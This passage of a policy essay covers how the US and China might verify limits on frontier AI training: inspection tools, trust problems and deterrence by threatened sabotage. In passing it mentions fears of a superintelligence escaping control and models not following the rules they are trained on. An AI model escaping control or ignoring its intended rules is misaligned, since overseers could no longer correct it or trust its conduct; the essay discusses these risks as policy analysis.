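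He proposes two ways to slow the loop. First, a technical body would measure what a monitoring tool leaked under repeated use and in combination with other data before anyone relied on it. Researchers have done this for six small verification tasks, but not for a whole inspection system. Second, teams would try to defeat the tools under conditions agreed in advance, with public funding sources, independent repetition and stated margins of error. A panel that both sides trusted would publish the conclusions but keep the methods secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives a reason for this secrecy when it warns that verification research could serve as a guide for evaders.

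Daley also says that none of this would help unless both governments prefer warning to surprise. If the leading country expects a small advantage to turn into a lasting monopoly, it has no reason to let its rival watch.

### The cost of demanding certainty

Panda and McKeon see a related danger in designing verification around worst-case scenarios. They argue that the worse a technology's possible consequences are, the harder it is for governments to stop thinking about such scenarios. American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. People who work on AI have similar fears about a superintelligence that escapes control, or a rival that reaches some threshold first. Panda and McKeon also observe that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, although the available technology limited it too.

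The invented example shows one drawback of ignoring their advice. A government that insists on catching 99 per cent of violations would need ten independent checks if each catches 40 per cent. Those ten checks would wrongly flag about 16 per cent of complying states, instead of 5 per cent. Only about 41 per cent of alarms would then be right, a smaller share than with fewer checks.

How much doubt a government tolerates must still depend on the potential harm. Most governments could accept a 2.5 per cent chance that a rival is secretly training a somewhat larger model. The same chance that it is preparing a pandemic is much worse, but rejecting the agreement would not remove that risk. In the example, the government would still face the original 10 per cent chance, and perhaps a higher one, because a rival that does not fear inspectors has less reason to hold back.

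Panda and McKeon want technical preparation to start even while an agreement looks unlikely, and they propose an exchange of verification experts. Their example is the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's sites. In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but they had not yet ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. The treaty came into force in 1990. Daley describes a slower process, in which an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that went into the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He doubts that there is that much time in the case of AI.

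An exchange of experts could begin with the current dialogue. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use it to prepare verification measures with China. For instance, American and Chinese engineers could both try to defeat the same network tap on the same rack of chips. They could then agree on how often the tap failed, even though they might still disagree about what level of risk was acceptable.

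### Why Beijing and Washington doubt each other

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts' claims that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. The location check described earlier, in which a chip answers a timed message, would use the kind of feature the regulator objected to. Even if the check were harmless, China would probably accept it only if its own engineers had helped design it or could replace it with their own equipment.

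MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Chinese officials told users to uninstall models made by the American company Anthropic, citing flaws that allowed American surveillance. American agencies already ban Chinese models from some government systems. These measures are one more reason to doubt that either country would trust a verdict from the other's AI.

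Many in Beijing also doubt the purpose of the talks. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, which warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July 2026 Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" while calling for AI to stay under human control. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. The programme also suggests that China would withhold information after a serious incident, as it did with Covid-19. If so, Beijing's silence after an alarm would be only weak evidence of a breach.

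American officials doubt that China would keep its word. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said in September 2026 that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He is right about small, secret projects, but too sweeping about training runs that need a hundred thousand chips. Earlier that month, the National Security Agency and two other agencies had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their answers, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress, claims in *Chapter 2 U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025) that Beijing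 often uses outright denials to mask malicious activity. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, wanted Americans to judge the September summit partly by whether it got China to carry out earlier commitments.

These statements suggest why many American officials would start nearer to 50 per cent than to 10 in the earlier table, and so find even a clean inspection unconvincing. None of them is evidence that China has broken a promise about military AI. Chinese officials have reasons to be similarly suspicious of the United States. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to overwhelm them. One option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that its models are meant to follow. But current training methods sometimes fail to make models behave as intended, so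 China could read the rules and still doubt that the models would follow them.

### What the two countries have tried before

In 2015 the United States and China promised not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through cyberspace "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. The agreement was short-lived. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, former US diplomat Jay Kimmel blames its wording, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A ban on using AI "to design a weapon" would have the same flaw.

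Disputes over other issues have also stopped cooperation. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military and law-enforcement dialogues as well as talks on climate change. A crisis over Taiwan could shut down an inspection system that depended on monthly meetings of officials, just when each side most wanted information. Equipment that kept recording during a suspension would help, if both sides had agreed beforehand not to switch it off.

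China has accepted foreign inspectors under financial pressure. Under US law, Chinese companies faced removal from US stock exchanges unless American regulators could inspect their auditors. In 2022 China let American inspectors examine audit files in Hong Kong, and the US regulator reported that it had full access for the first time. Audit files are far less sensitive than military computing, and only China had to admit inspectors, but the case shows that Chinese objections to foreign inspection are not absolute.

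Five days after the Shenzhen summit, Chinese and Western researchers published a more hopeful study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, through the Safe AI Forum (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They draw on lessons from past cooperation between the two countries and present verification as a way to make more cooperation possible, by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. They would first turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They then set out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Oversight seems to include the visits and embedded evaluators described earlier, proof to include cryptographic proofs and perhaps recomputation, and infrastructure to include network taps and chip security features.

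The invented example supports combining the approaches, because they would probably fail for different reasons. An official can lie to a visitor but can't easily forge a cryptographic proof, while the proof covers only work that the operator has disclosed. Shih and colleagues also want research and development that both countries trust, which would directly address Chinese fears about American chips. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and Shih and colleagues say that practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will need more research and testing, as well as the involvement of public authorities and industry.

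Other specialists would put off verification for now. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Lewis said "The short answer is no" when asked whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage. He cited differences in how the two countries see the risks and a lack of data, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), and preferred to discuss standards and guidelines. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing", beginning with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control, arguing that AI is a general-purpose capability and not a class of weapons that inspectors can count.

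NIPP's objection is strong against a treaty that tried to count AI, but weaker against a narrower rule about large training runs. Governments could also pursue selective sharing and verification research at the same time. For example, officials from two governments could exchange incident reports this year while engineers tested equipment that neither government had yet promised to use.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

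The main alternative to cooperative checking is for each state to threaten to wreck the other's most dangerous AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A state far ahead in AI could threaten its rivals' survival.
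2. The rivals would therefore rather stop such a project than wait for it to succeed.
3. They have the means, from covert cyberattacks on a training run to, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centres.
4. Each state knows this and so has reason not to make a bid for dominance.

This approach is attractive because no state has to admit inspectors or trust another state's signature. Spies and satellites supply the evidence, and each government decides for itself when to act. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this situation already exists, and want states to make it more stable by stating clearly how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and making them more transparent.

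A government that relied on sabotage would need better evidence than an inspectorate does. If it attacked whenever a violation was 63 per cent likely, as in the invented example, more than a third of its attacks would hit a state that had broken no rule. Inspectors can apologise and leave after a false alarm, but a missile kills people and, as at al-Shifa, destroys much of the evidence that could have shown the attacker was wrong.

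Deciding what should trigger an attack is also hard. AI models improve gradually, with no distinct event like a missile launch, and rivals may disagree about when a project becomes intolerable. Covert sabotage could fail as a deterrent because a corrupted training run may look like an ordinary fault, so the victim might repair it and carry on. Open sabotage would send a clear message but invite retaliation. A state that expected either kind of sabotage would have reason to bury its data centres or spread them out, which would make them harder for satellites to find.

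Supporters could reply that most deterrent threats never have to be carried out, and that without them a dangerous race might have no limit. That is a serious argument about very large projects, but it hardly applies to a laboratory with two servers and a downloaded model, because states cannot sabotage a computer they have not found. Threats would also have mixed effects on inspections, since a state that feared an attack would have good reason to welcome inspectors who could clear it and equally good reason not to give them a list of its data centres.
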